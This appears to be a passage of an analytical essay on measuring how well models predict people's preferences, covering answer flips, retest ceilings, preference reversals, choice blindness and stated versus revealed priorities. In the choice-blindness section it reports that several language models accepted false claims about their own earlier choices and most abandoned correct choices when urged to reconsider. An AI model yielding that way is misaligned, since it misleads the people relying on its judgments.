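Suppose that a test offers two options per question and that the reader has a settled preference on each. Let a be the model's true accuracy, the share of settled preferences it predicts correctly, and let e be the flip rate, the probability that a stated answer differs from the settled preference. The model earns a mark when it is right and the reader does not flip, which happens with probability a(1 − e). It also earns one when it is wrong and the reader flips, with probability (1 − a)e. Adding the two gives

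observed agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If we treat each person's usual answer as their settled preference, the flip rate for the least stable kidney pair is 14.2%, and a perfect model would score 85.8%, the ceiling for that pair. Differences between models also shrink, because the formula multiplies a by 1 − 2e, which is 0.716 here. A true improvement of 5 points therefore appears as 3.6 points.

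| Flip rate | Score of a perfect model | A true gain of 5 points appears as | Sample needed to detect it, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 5.0 points | 1.0 times |
| 5% | 95% | 4.5 points | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 90% | 4.0 points | 1.6 times |
| 14.2% | 85.8% | 3.6 points | 2.0 times |
| 20% | 80% | 3.0 points | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 70% | 2.0 points | 6.3 times |

The last column is 1/(1 − 2e)², since halving a difference roughly quadruples the sample needed to detect it. The sample needed is usually a little larger than this implies because flips also pull scores toward 50%, where they vary more by chance. Suppose one interface produces models with a true accuracy of 75% and the other 70%, and the news service wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference using 15 pairs of articles per reader. Without flips it needs about 83 readers per interface, even if all readers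 are equally predictable. At a flip rate of 14.2% it needs about 182, several times as many as the GATE and OPEN experiments had in each condition.

People would rarely answer a whole test as inconsistently as its most controversial question, because most tests include some easy items, and the kidney study shows that people hardly ever change their answers to those. Inconsistent answers to the close questions may also explain why the average score in the heart transplant study rose when Zilberstein and colleagues left those questions out.

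If everyone flips at the same rate, the noise makes a real difference harder to see but does not create one. The comparison is misleading when flip rates differ between the groups. Suppose both interfaces produce models with a true accuracy of 85%, but the chat is tiring, so readers who used it judge the test articles less carefully. Readers in the paired-choice group flip on 10% of the articles, and readers in the chat group flip on 15%.

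- Paired choices: 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.80 = 78.0%
- Chat: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.70 = 74.5%

The paired choices appear to be 3.5 points better, although the service learned equally well from both. The chat would need a true accuracy of 90% just to draw level. A larger sample would make matters worse, since it would give the false difference a more impressive p-value. The same thing can happen when each group's reference answers come from its own interface and one interface is easier to answer consistently. (An interface may also push everyone's answers in a particular direction, which is a separate problem.)

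### When flips are not independent

The formula assumes that a reader is equally likely to change their answer whether the model gets the question right or wrong. This is often false, because questions where the options are close are hard for both the reader and the model.

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of articles. On 80 of them, the reader has a clear preference and never flips, and the model is always right. The other 20 are close, so the reader flips 40% of the time and the model is right only half the time. The model's true accuracy is 90%, and the average flip rate is 8%. With those averages, the formula gives an expected score of 83.6%. But the model's expected score is 90%, because it gains as many marks from flips as it loses. If the service "corrected" the 90% for an 8% flip rate, it would report a true accuracy of almost 98%.

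Failing to predict those 20 close calls may also matter little in practice. A reader who is nearly indifferent between two articles loses little when the service picks the wrong one. This argument is weaker for kidney allocation because, as Boerstler and colleagues observe, patients care who gets the kidney even if the person choosing is indifferent.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues apply a similar idea to training language models. Their method lets the chance of a flip vary from one comparison to another, instead of assuming one flip rate for the whole dataset.

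Answers can also flip in only one direction. Suppose a reader wants to read 50 of 100 articles, but also says yes to one in five of the unwanted ones because they sound worthy. Two models each make ten errors. The first recommends ten unwanted articles, and the second rejects ten wanted ones. The models are equally accurate, but the first matches 84% of the reader's answers on average and the second 80%, because the first sometimes makes the same mistake as the reader.

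In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is not symmetric noise around a common value. Part of the association between consistency and severity may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 has little room to vary and will look both severe and consistent. The finding also compares different people, so it doesn't show that any one person's ratings tend to become more lenient when they change. Removing inconsistent people still changes the results, so it is not a neutral way to clean a dataset.

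A score can even exceed the supposed ceiling if the training answers and reference answers share an error. For example, if a reader tends to pick the article on the left, a model that can see the positions will learn to do the same and score higher for it. Retesting the reader with the articles in the same positions would not reveal the problem, because the reader would repeat the error and appear reliable.

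### Estimating the flip rate from a retest

Nobody observes the settled preference directly, but two rounds of answers are enough to estimate how often people depart from it. With two options, a person gives the same answer twice if they flip on neither occasion or on both:

retest agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Writing r for retest agreement, one can solve this for the flip rate and then use the flip rate to recover the model's true accuracy from its score:

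e = (1 − √(2r − 1)) / 2

a = (observed agreement − e) / (1 − 2e)

The 68% retest agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies a flip rate of 20%, ignoring any answers of "about the same". A model that scored 68% on such judgments would have a true accuracy of 80%. The flip rate is uncertain because the pairs came from just ten people and there were only 75 of them, which leaves a margin of error on the retest agreement that allows a flip rate from about 12% to 31%.

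The calculation also assumes the same flip rate for every question. If people instead had fixed preferences on 36 pairs out of 100 and tossed a coin on the other 64, they would repeat all 36 fixed answers and, by chance, half of the others, so retest agreement would again be 68%. But a perfect model could match only the 36 fixed answers and half of the coin tosses, so the ceiling would be 68% instead of 80%. Mixtures of these two cases give ceilings in between, so retest agreement alone only narrows the ceiling to a range. The kidney results, with flip rates near zero on some pairs and around 14% on others, suggest that the lower part of that range is plausible.

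The range can be wide enough to change how we judge a model. The model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* matched 72.8% of strong preferences, and retest agreement on those preferences was 73.9%. That puts the ceiling between 73.9% and 84.6%, before allowing for the small sample. The model may already be near the ceiling, or it may have about 12 points left to gain.

The time between tests also affects the estimate. People who repeat a test after ten minutes may remember their answers, which makes them look more consistent than they are. After a month, some will have changed their minds, and the formula will count the change as noise.

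### Dividing by retest agreement

A simpler correction has become influential in research that uses language models to imitate particular people. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and predicted the person's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Participants answered the questions after the interview and again two weeks later.

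The model matched 68.85% of people's first answers, and people matched 81.25% of their own. Park and colleagues divide the first figure by the second to get a normalised accuracy of 0.85, which they describe as predicting people's answers 85% as accurately as people replicate them. Models given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71, well below the 0.85 reached with interviews.

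Normalised accuracy divides a model's accuracy by people's retest agreement, and it can exceed 100%. If people answer two-option questions against their underlying preference 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, a perfect model matches 80% of their answers while they match only 68% of their own. The model's normalised accuracy is then 118%. The model scores higher than the retest because it is compared with one noisy answer, while the retest compares two. A normalised accuracy of 100% means that the model predicts an answer as well as another answer from the same person would, which can still leave a good deal to learn about that person.

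The survey questions had 3.7 options on average, so the two-option formula doesn't apply directly. If people flip equally often on every question and their flips are spread evenly over the other options, the same reasoning gives a flip rate of about 10% and a ceiling of about 90%. If they have fixed answers to some questions and choose at random on the rest, the ceiling equals the retest agreement of 81%. The interview-based model thus achieved between 77% and 85% of the best possible score. Park and colleagues report 85%, the top of this range.

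Two other features of the ratio make it look better. Random guessing would have matched 27% of the answers, so its normalised accuracy would have been 0.33 rather than zero. The model also predicted the first set of answers, which people gave soon after the interview. Anyone who really changed their mind over the next two weeks lowered the retest agreement, and so raised the ratio, without making the model's task harder.

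Dividing is riskier still when researchers do it for each person separately. For five economic games involving real money, Park and colleagues report an average normalised correlation of 0.66 with a standard deviation of 2.83. If a person's two sets of choices are almost uncorrelated, the divisor is close to zero and the ratio can be a very large positive or negative number. The average of such ratios is therefore a poor guide to a typical person. The paper also gives the raw errors for the games, and by that measure the interview-based model did not differ significantly from the simpler ones.

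### The magic barrier

Recommender researchers described such a ceiling much earlier and named it the "magic barrier" in 2004. They usually measured error by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. If a viewer gives a film three stars half the time and four stars the other half, the best prediction is 3.5. That prediction is always off by half a star, so no system can get the error for that film below 0.5. Across many viewers and films, the barrier is the square root of the average variance in people's repeated ratings.

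An error below the barrier is suspicious because the system may have overfitted to one set of ratings. Jasberg and Sizov show that the barrier is also uncertain, because it depends on which ratings people happened to give that day. If ratings of every film vary by half a star, the barrier for a test of 200 ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.025, so a perfect recommender might get an error of 0.48 on one occasion and 0.52 on another.

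Jasberg and Sizov compared three recommenders as the same people rated the same trailers repeatedly, and the ranking of the recommenders changed between rounds. One recommender always predicted each person's average rating, which made it optimal by construction, yet it came out best in some rounds and worst in another. They conclude that very good systems cannot be ranked reliably. This is too pessimistic for a large test, because competing systems are scored against the same ratings, so some of the random error cancels out in the comparison. The error does not cancel out when two elicitation interfaces are tested on separate groups of people.

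### Removing noise without removing disagreement

In 2021, Gordon and colleagues proposed a method called disagreement deconvolution for tasks such as detecting toxic comments, where several people label each item. Developers normally score a classifier against the majority label. Disagreement deconvolution uses data on how often people contradict themselves to estimate the label each person would usually give, then scores the classifier against all of those labels. On one toxicity task, this lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

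The corrections described earlier raise a model's score, but this one lowered it because the standard of truth is different. A majority vote hides the people who consistently disagree with it, and a classifier that gives everyone the same verdict must be wrong about some of them. Removing the random flips showed that much of the remaining disagreement was real. A model fitted to one reader is scored against that reader's own answers, so removing flips usually raises its score.

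Other methods change the data instead of the score. *Understand your Users* (2025) reviews techniques that identify inconsistent recommender ratings and remove or correct them. This is a sensible way to clean training data, but doing it to the reference answers changes what the score measures. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the strong preferences because people had repeated the slight ones so inconsistently. That left 291 of the 673 pairs on which participants had expressed a preference. The model's 72.8% score therefore covers only clear-cut cases, while a chatbot would also have to choose a response in the other 382.

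## Can an interface change the answers it is scored against?

An interface can also shift people's answers in a predictable direction, and unlike random flips, that shift does not average out in a larger sample. Suppose the news service's chat leads readers to think of themselves as serious people. If they still think of themselves that way when they judge the test articles, the service is scoring the chat against answers that the chat helped to produce.

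### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Psychologists showed more than fifty years ago that the form of a question can change which of two things a person appears to prefer. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) used pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value (the average payout over many plays). In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

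In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. When students had chosen the safer bet, they usually put a higher price on the riskier one, even though people should ask more for the bet they would rather play.

| Experiment | People | Type of price | Chose safer bet but priced riskier one higher | Chose riskier bet but priced safer one higher |
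|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Selling, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Buying, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Selling, bets played for money | 56% | 11% |

Random inconsistency can't explain this pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit a model in which people had the same true preference in both tasks and made random errors in each, but no possible set of probabilities could reproduce the results. Indifference doesn't explain it either. Participants rated the strength of each choice from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). When they chose the safer bet, the average rating was 3.1 whether or not their prices later contradicted the choice.

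Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward too little. In the first experiment, selling prices for the riskier bets averaged $3.56 above expected value, while those for the safer bets averaged 7 cents below it. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice* (Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, 1990) developed the more general idea that an attribute counts for more when it resembles the form of the answer, as a prize in dollars resembles a price in dollars.

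The second experiment, which had 49 pairs, supports this explanation. Differences in the possible losses were strongly related to people's choices (a correlation of 0.82) but not to their prices. The relative size of the prizes was related to prices (0.55) but not to choices (−0.03). People seem to have weighed losses and prizes differently depending on whether they were asked to choose or to set a price.

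Carelessness is unlikely to explain the reversals in the third experiment, where participants saw every bet three times and could revise their answers before they became binding. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also report reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

### Choosing and matching

The effect also occurs outside gambling. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, compared choosing with matching, in which people fill in a missing figure to make two options equally good. In one problem, a road safety programme would limit deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and another would limit them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. About two-thirds of those who chose directly preferred the first programme, which would prevent 70 more deaths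 for an extra $43 million.

Other participants saw the problem with one figure missing and supplied it themselves. Someone who thinks the first programme would be worth $30 million, for example, should reject it at $55 million. Only about 4% gave figures that implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

Psychologists call this the prominence effect, because the most important attribute has more influence on choices than on matching. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports that its influence on ratings falls between the two. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that people give the main attribute more weight when they are trying to tell options apart than when they are trying to make them equal. If this holds for news, a reader who cares most about depth will seem to care about it more when choosing between pairs of articles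 than when rating articles one by one.

### Defending the option they rejected

People can also fail to notice when someone else changes their answer. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On three of each person's 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The figure rises to no more than 26% when it includes people who said afterwards that they had noticed.

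Raters judged the explanations of swapped faces to be as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some people cited features that only the rejected face had. Others gave reasons that applied only to the face they had originally picked, so the original choice still influenced some explanations.

This failure to notice is called choice blindness. It shows that people can sincerely give reasons they made up afterward, which is a problem for any interface that asks people to explain their choices. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because a person can have a real preference and still forget which face they pointed to, or trust the experimenter more than their own memory.

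Telling people what they prefer can also change their later preferences. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), after a swap gave people a face they had rejected, they rated it higher and were more likely to choose it in a second round.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the trick on the kind of judgment that chatbot developers collect. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the rejected response as the participant's choice and asked them to justify it. Participants objected in 18 of the 200 trials (9%). One participant had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the "morning star". When the page instead showed a response that called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

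The analysis counted no detection in the other 91% of trials, but that figure overstates how often people were fooled, because a detection counted only if the written justification explicitly said that the response was the wrong one. All 18 objections came from eleven people, and another nine described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards without having objected. Nobody swaps the answers in ordinary data collection, so the data used to train chatbots still record what people clicked, although Wu argues that choice blindness corrupts them. The finding is more worrying for a system that shows users a summary of their tastes and treats silence as agreement.

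Replacing people with language models would not remove the problem. Wu also told 15 models, in a calm tone, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, but the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time. When Wu instead described a model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. All 15 models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may behave differently. Still, developers who test interfaces on simulated users need to check that the users' answers don't depend on the interface's messages.

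### What is there to be accurate about?

Researchers disagree about what these results imply, because they disagree about what exists before anyone asks a question.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each person has a stable utility for every option and that answers vary around it by chance. Under that assumption, accurate elicitation means recovering those utilities, and an interface that pushes answers in one direction is biased. If someone chooses the safer bet but puts a higher price on the riskier one, at least one answer must be wrong. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation suggests that the error is in the price, because it depends too heavily on the amount that could be won.

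In the 1990s, the economist Charles Plott proposed a different account, the discovered preference hypothesis, in which people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and real incentives to find out what they are. On this view, accurate elicitation means predicting the answers a person would give after that experience. The news service should then trust a reader's opinion of long investigations more after the reader has finished a few.

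In *The potential learning effect of a MCDA approach on consumer preferences*, Oliveira and Dias review 12 studies in which people answered a series of questions about their preferences, and report signs of learning in all but two. However, people might be learning how to answer that kind of question rather than what they want, and the two are hard to separate.

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 people in their third experiment and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after learning how someone could exploit them. That person could sell them the riskier bet at their own high price, trade it for the safer bet they would rather play, buy that bet back at their lower price, and start again. The other two refused to change any answers.

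The nine participants who revised their answers could be evidence for discovered preferences, but some may have given in because the interviewer pressed harder when people resisted. Participants also played no bets, apart from practice rounds, until they had set all their prices, so the experiment is a weak test of whether longer experience would have removed the reversals.

Slovic (1995) and the decision researchers Payne, Bettman and Schkade hold that people often lack a complete set of preferences and construct a preference when asked, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. On this view, the price a person states and the choice they make can conflict without either being a mistake. Accurate elicitation can only mean predicting what a person will say under specified conditions, ideally those of the decision that matters. Payne, Bettman and Schkade also suggest judging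 how well people construct their preferences, much as a building code sets standards for a house. An interface that helped readers consider the relevant trade-offs could be better by this standard even if its agreement score were no higher.

Constructed preferences can still be predictable. For example, Ghafouri and colleagues say that a person who prefers A to B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which a model can reasonably learn. They distinguish this from having no preference and from giving answers that depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the options.

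A question also can't produce just any answer. The participants in the kidney study hardly ever changed their minds about the easy pairs, and Lichtenstein and Slovic had to design their bets carefully to get so many reversals. Each account may be right about different judgments. A reader may have a settled dislike of golf coverage, need to try a few long investigations before knowing whether they like them, and have no opinion about a proposed podcast until the service asks for one.

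The same interview can look helpful or harmful depending on whether people's preferences are stable. Li and colleagues asked participants whether the questioning had raised issues they had not considered. Questions written by a language model raised such issues more in moral reasoning and email validation than in news. Raising new issues may be one of the interview's main benefits if people discover or construct their preferences, but if preferences are stable, new issues are useful only as reminders of things the person already cared about.

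But an interviewer can also give one issue too much attention. When Li and colleagues tried the open model Mixtral as the interviewer, one participant told it they loved post-apocalyptic fiction. The model stayed on that theme for more than ten turns, until the participant asked to talk about running instead. It then asked about running as preparation for emergencies. Someone who has just had that conversation may well judge an article about disaster planning differently.

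### When the test has the same format as the interface

If the form of a question affects the answer, an interface has an advantage when the test uses the same form. Lichtenstein and Slovic's results give an idea of how large the advantage can be. Imagine a model that knows every price a participant set and predicts that they will choose the bet they priced higher. It would have matched 54% of choices in the first experiment, 60% in the second and 63% in the third. These scores are not much better than guessing, even though the model would have known everything the prices could reveal about which bet each person valued more. (The bets were designed to produce reversals, so the gap would usually be smaller.)

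The same thing could happen with news articles. Suppose a reader's paired choices follow the weights in the earlier example, 3 for depth and 1 for local relevance. When the same reader rates articles one at a time, depth counts for less, as the prominence effect would predict, and the weights are 2 and 2. The first weights favour Article A by 0.8, and the second favour Article B by 0.4. One model learns the first weights perfectly from the choices, and another learns the second weights perfectly from the ratings.

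| | Choice-trained model (predicts Article A) | Rating-trained model (predicts Article B) |
|---|---|---|
| Reader chooses between the articles | Right 69% of the time | Right 31% of the time |
| Reader rates each article | Right 40% of the time | Right 60% of the time |

The interface that matches the format of the service's test scores higher, whichever format that is. The size of the bias depends on how many pairs the two sets of weights disagree about, because the models make the same prediction on all other pairs. A retest in the same format would not reveal this bias, just as it would not reveal a habit of picking the article on the left.

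Some published results are more exposed to this problem than others. GATE's news test had the same format as its two labelling methods, yet open-ended questions scored higher than both. This result is more convincing than it would have been if the test had resembled an interview.

The test of OPEN used pairs of articles, which should have favoured its paired questions. Open-ended questions still scored far higher when a language model made all the predictions, so the test format can't explain their success there either. But the format may have contributed to the top score of the complete OPEN system, which combined paired questions with a model built to predict paired choices. Testing every interface in more than one format would help show how much it contributed.

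A service that can use only one format should choose the one closest to the decision its users will face. A reader looking at a page of headlines chooses among articles rather than scoring each one, so paired choices are probably a better test for the news service than ratings.

### When users move toward the model

An interface can also raise its score by changing people's judgments to match the model's predictions. Suppose a chat produces a model that matches 70% of the judgments people would have made without the chat. If the chat then changes their judgments to match the model's predictions on a third of the remaining 30%, agreement rises to 80%, although the model's predictions have not changed.

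If a is the share of untouched judgments that the model matches and m is the share of disagreements on which users move to its side, then

observed agreement = a + m(1 − a)

Now suppose that paired choices don't change readers' opinions and produce a model that matches 75% of their judgments. The chat wins by 80% to 75%, even though its model was 5 points less accurate about readers' original judgments. Under the formula, the least accurate models also gain the most. If readers adopt a third of a model's mistaken predictions, a model that started at 50% gains almost 17 points, while one that started at 90% gains about 3.

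People adjust their judgments to predictions they see, so ratings collected after a recommender displays its predictions partly reflect those predictions. In 2003, Cosley and colleagues asked users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to re-rate films. When the researchers displayed predicted ratings that were deliberately too high or too low, the new ratings shifted in the same direction. Adomavicius and colleagues later found a similar effect with a television programme, which people rated more highly after seeing a high invented rating than after seeing a low one.

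This affects interfaces that let people correct the model as they go. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed two of their groups what the model had inferred from each choice, and the later choices in the same session also served as reference answers. Some people may have started making choices that matched the description on the screen. That could bias a comparison between the groups, though it matters less for the main comparisons, which were between two models of the same person.

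Readers' answers can move toward the model's predictions even if they never see those predictions. If a chat keeps returning to climate policy, readers may start to expect that they want climate articles, and a language model given the transcript will predict the same.

If the chat reminds a reader of a good reason to want local news, their new judgment may be a better guide to what they will enjoy. But the chat has then improved the reader's answers, and the extra 10 points are still not evidence that it found out more about the reader.

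### How GATE checked for shifts

Li and colleagues checked whether talking to a language model changed people's preferences. For each test item, they compared the share of people who said yes after a GATE method with the share who said yes after writing a prompt without a language model. If the interviews had made people keener on serious articles, for example, the two shares would have differed on those items. The shares were generally close, and Li and colleagues concluded that the interviews had not changed people's preferences.

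The check can detect a large shift in one direction, but not opposite shifts that cancel out. Suppose 50 of 100 readers would want to read an article and 50 would not, and the model is wrong about 15 readers in each group. After the chat, five of those 15 in each group adopt the model's prediction, so five readers change from no to yes and five from yes to no. The share who say yes is still 50%, but agreement with the model has risen from 70% to 80%. GATE's comparison could therefore miss the whole bonus in the earlier example.

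This kind of shift is more plausible than a uniform one, because each person has a different interview. A reader who talks about science for five minutes may become keener on science, while another becomes keener on sport. The model would predict these changes, since it reads the same transcripts.

The comparison is also imprecise for any single item. In the news domain, 30 people wrote prompts and 92 used a GATE method. For an article that half of all readers would like, chance alone could produce a difference of about 20 percentage points between the groups. A shift on one or two articles could easily go unnoticed, though a consistent shift across many would be easier to see. Combining the three GATE methods could hide an effect of just one of them.

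The people who wrote prompts had also just spent up to five minutes describing their preferences, which may have changed their later judgments. If writing and chatting both made people more consistent with what they had just said, the two groups would look alike even though both had changed.

### A before-and-after test with vehicles

A more direct approach is to ask the same people the same questions before and after they use an interface. Oliveira and Dias did this with 219 people and vehicles that included electric, hybrid, diesel and petrol models. Participants first answered nine questions by picking the best and worst of three vehicles in each. On another day, they completed a more demanding task, adjusting prices, ranges and other features until two vehicles seemed equally attractive. On a third occasion, they answered the original nine questions again.

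Only 8% of people gave exactly the same answers to all nine questions before and after the middle task. Oliveira and Dias also used each set of answers to rank six vehicles, and only 15% of people had the same ranking both times. They suggest that the middle task may have helped people learn or construct their preferences.

Ordinary inconsistency could account for much of the change behind the 8% figure, because repeating nine answers exactly is difficult. If everyone had a 76% chance of repeating each answer, only about 8% would repeat all nine. The flip rate on the least stable kidney pair implies the same 76% retest agreement, even though those participants only had to choose between two patients.

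The direction of the changes is more informative. If the middle task had influenced people, their rankings should have moved toward the one implied by their answers to that task. Among people whose rankings changed, 25% moved toward it on every pair of vehicles that switched places, and 23% moved away from it on every such pair. Oliveira and Dias interpret the first group as evidence of a strong influence, but random changes would also produce two groups of about equal size.

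The diesel and the ordinary hybrid provide better evidence. Between the first and last rounds, 71 people changed how they ranked the two. Of these, 48 moved toward the hybrid and 23 toward the diesel, a split that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The middle task had put the hybrid ahead for 66 of the 71, so most of the changes were toward the vehicle it had put ahead.

Even so, the middle task may not have been the cause. The first round itself could have led people to read about hybrids or talk to friends who owned one. Oliveira and Dias report no comparison group that answered the nine questions twice without the task in between. Such a group would show how many people would have moved toward the hybrid anyway.

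## Do the priorities people state match the choices they make?

The news service could give readers a settings page with sliders for depth, local relevance and other qualities, instead of asking about particular articles. It could then grade its models against the slider settings, much as Bo and colleagues scored chatbots against people's ratings of their own tastes. But this standard is useful only if readers' slider settings match the articles they choose.

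Studies of this question compare what people say about their tastes in general with what they say about particular stories or chatbot responses. Researchers often call the judgments of particular items "revealed preferences", but most are hypothetical, so they are stated preferences too.

### Reported weights and fitted weights

Psychologists have long made such comparisons with a method called policy capturing. A researcher shows someone many cases with known features, records their judgment of each case, and estimates how much weight the person gave each feature. The researcher can then compare the estimated weights with the weights the person reports. In an early study, *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks based on 11 factors. For both brokers, the effect of one factor often depended on the others, which a weighted sum can't represent.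 Slovic thought the technique could give experts insight into their own thinking.

Later comparisons generally found that people's reports only partly matched their fitted weights. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little access to the causes of their judgments and explain them with plausible theories instead. A reader who picks an article because of its photograph may say that the subject was important, since that is a sensible reason. On this account, explanations are accurate only when the theory happens to be right.

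The lens model, which Kenneth Hammond introduced to the study of judgment in 1955, suggests another reason for a mismatch. Readers can't observe depth directly, so they infer it from cues such as an article's length or the number of people it quotes. A reader may know that they value depth but not how much length contributes to their impression of it. A researcher who measured depth by counting quotations would then find a mismatch, even though the reader had reported their priorities correctly.

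Under favourable conditions, people can accurately report how much each attribute counts in their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had each participant make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, and participants later reported how much weight they had given each one. The correlation between the weights a person reported and those fitted to their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 in one with films. The researchers described the home experiments to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44, with only three predicting 0.80 or higher.

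About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 after excluding these people. Participants could also have worked out their weights by remembering what they chose. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed other people a participant's choices and paid them to estimate the weights accurately. These observers' estimates had average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so the participants probably knew something about how they chose that observers could not infer from the choices.

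However, the study's conditions made it easier for participants to report their priorities accurately. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing, and the researchers asked about the same attributes shown in the table. A news article doesn't list attributes such as depth for the reader, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when it is less explicit.

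### Sliders and ratings in PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people to rate on sliders how important it was that a chatbot be factual, safe, creative and so on. Most then held several conversations. In each one, up to four language models answered the person's opening message, and the person rated every answer from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Afterwards, participants rated the best answer on the same qualities and said how much each quality had influenced their choice. These later ratings correlated only weakly with the slider ratings. Kirk and colleagues thought the conversations, the models or the design of the task might explain this.

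The sliders also did little to distinguish people. Factual, well-written and helpful responses received average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100, so most participants rated these qualities similarly high.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM to test whether people who say they care more about a quality also reward it more in their ratings. They analysed 29,347 rated responses from 1,396 participants and devised a measurable text feature for each of seven qualities on the survey. For "factual and informative", they counted numbers and capitalised words. For "safe", they counted cautious phrases, and for "helpful and relevant", they measured how close the response's meaning was to the request. They compared only responses to the same message, so a person's tendency to rate everything generously didn't affect the results.

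Their model gives person i the following weight on feature k:

weight = βₖ + γₖSᵢₖ

Here βₖ is the average weight, Sᵢₖ is the importance the person gave the matching quality relative to the other qualities, and γₖ is how much the weight rises with each unit of stated importance. If people reward what they say they care about, γₖ should be positive. But its average across the seven qualities was only 0.09 rating points (p = 0.30), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25. Helpfulness was a partial exception. The average weight on relevance to the request was 3.69 points, and each unit of stated importance added 0.69, but the increase was not significant after correction for testing seven qualities.

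Some of the strongest influences on ratings were features that the survey had not asked about.

| Text feature | Change in rating per standard deviation of the feature | Matching survey item |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | None |
| Relevance to the request | +3.69 | Helpful and relevant |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | None |
| Coherence | +1.58 | Well-written and coherent |
| Phrases of caution | +0.05 | Safe |
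| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 | None |

These figures don't show that people like length for its own sake, because longer responses also tended to strike people as more factual. The lens model would predict this, since length may be one of the cues people use to infer that a response is informative. The count of numbers and capitalised words was hardly related to how factual a response seemed.

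Chen and colleagues therefore tried measures closer to what people perceive. When they combined their twelve text features to predict people's perceptions of each quality, the average γ was 0.42. γ rose to 0.93 (p < 0.001) when they also used other participants' average perceptions of the language model that wrote the response. People who said safety was relatively important tended to give higher ratings to models that others found safe.

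A general liking for good models does not fully explain this result. When Chen and colleagues matched each priority with perceptions of a different quality, the average fell to −0.06. But the effect is small, at about one point, while the best and worst responses in a typical conversation were 52 points apart. It would rarely change which response a person liked best.

### Asking for shorter answers

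Participants' written comments were more informative about their length preferences than the sliders were. Chen and colleagues looked for comments that asked for shorter or longer responses. People who asked for shorter responses in their other conversations gave length less weight, and people who asked for longer ones gave it more. The relationship held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so people were not simply describing the ratings they had just given.

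The estimated effect is large for people who complained often. Someone who asked for shorter responses in half of their other conversations, and never for longer ones, would have a weight on length about 3 points lower, a drop of more than half the average weight. But few people did this. The search found requests for shorter responses from only 7% of participants and for longer ones from 24%, though it missed most requests, according to an independent check of a sample. The researchers did not originally plan this analysis, so it needs repeating on new data.

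The contrast with the sliders still suggests that the news service should ask about concrete things. Answers to "Do you want shorter articles?" may predict a reader's choices better than answers to "How important is clarity?" Complaints also have an advantage over a settings page because the reader has just seen what they are complaining about.

When participants said they had chosen a response because it was creative, they usually also rated it as creative, but the reasons they gave were only weakly related to the responses' measured features. Chen and colleagues point out that participants gave their reasons and ratings at the same time, so the agreement could partly reflect similar wording or reconstruction after the choice. Such reasons describe how a response seemed to the person but don't identify what made it seem that way.

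### Can a profile predict choices?

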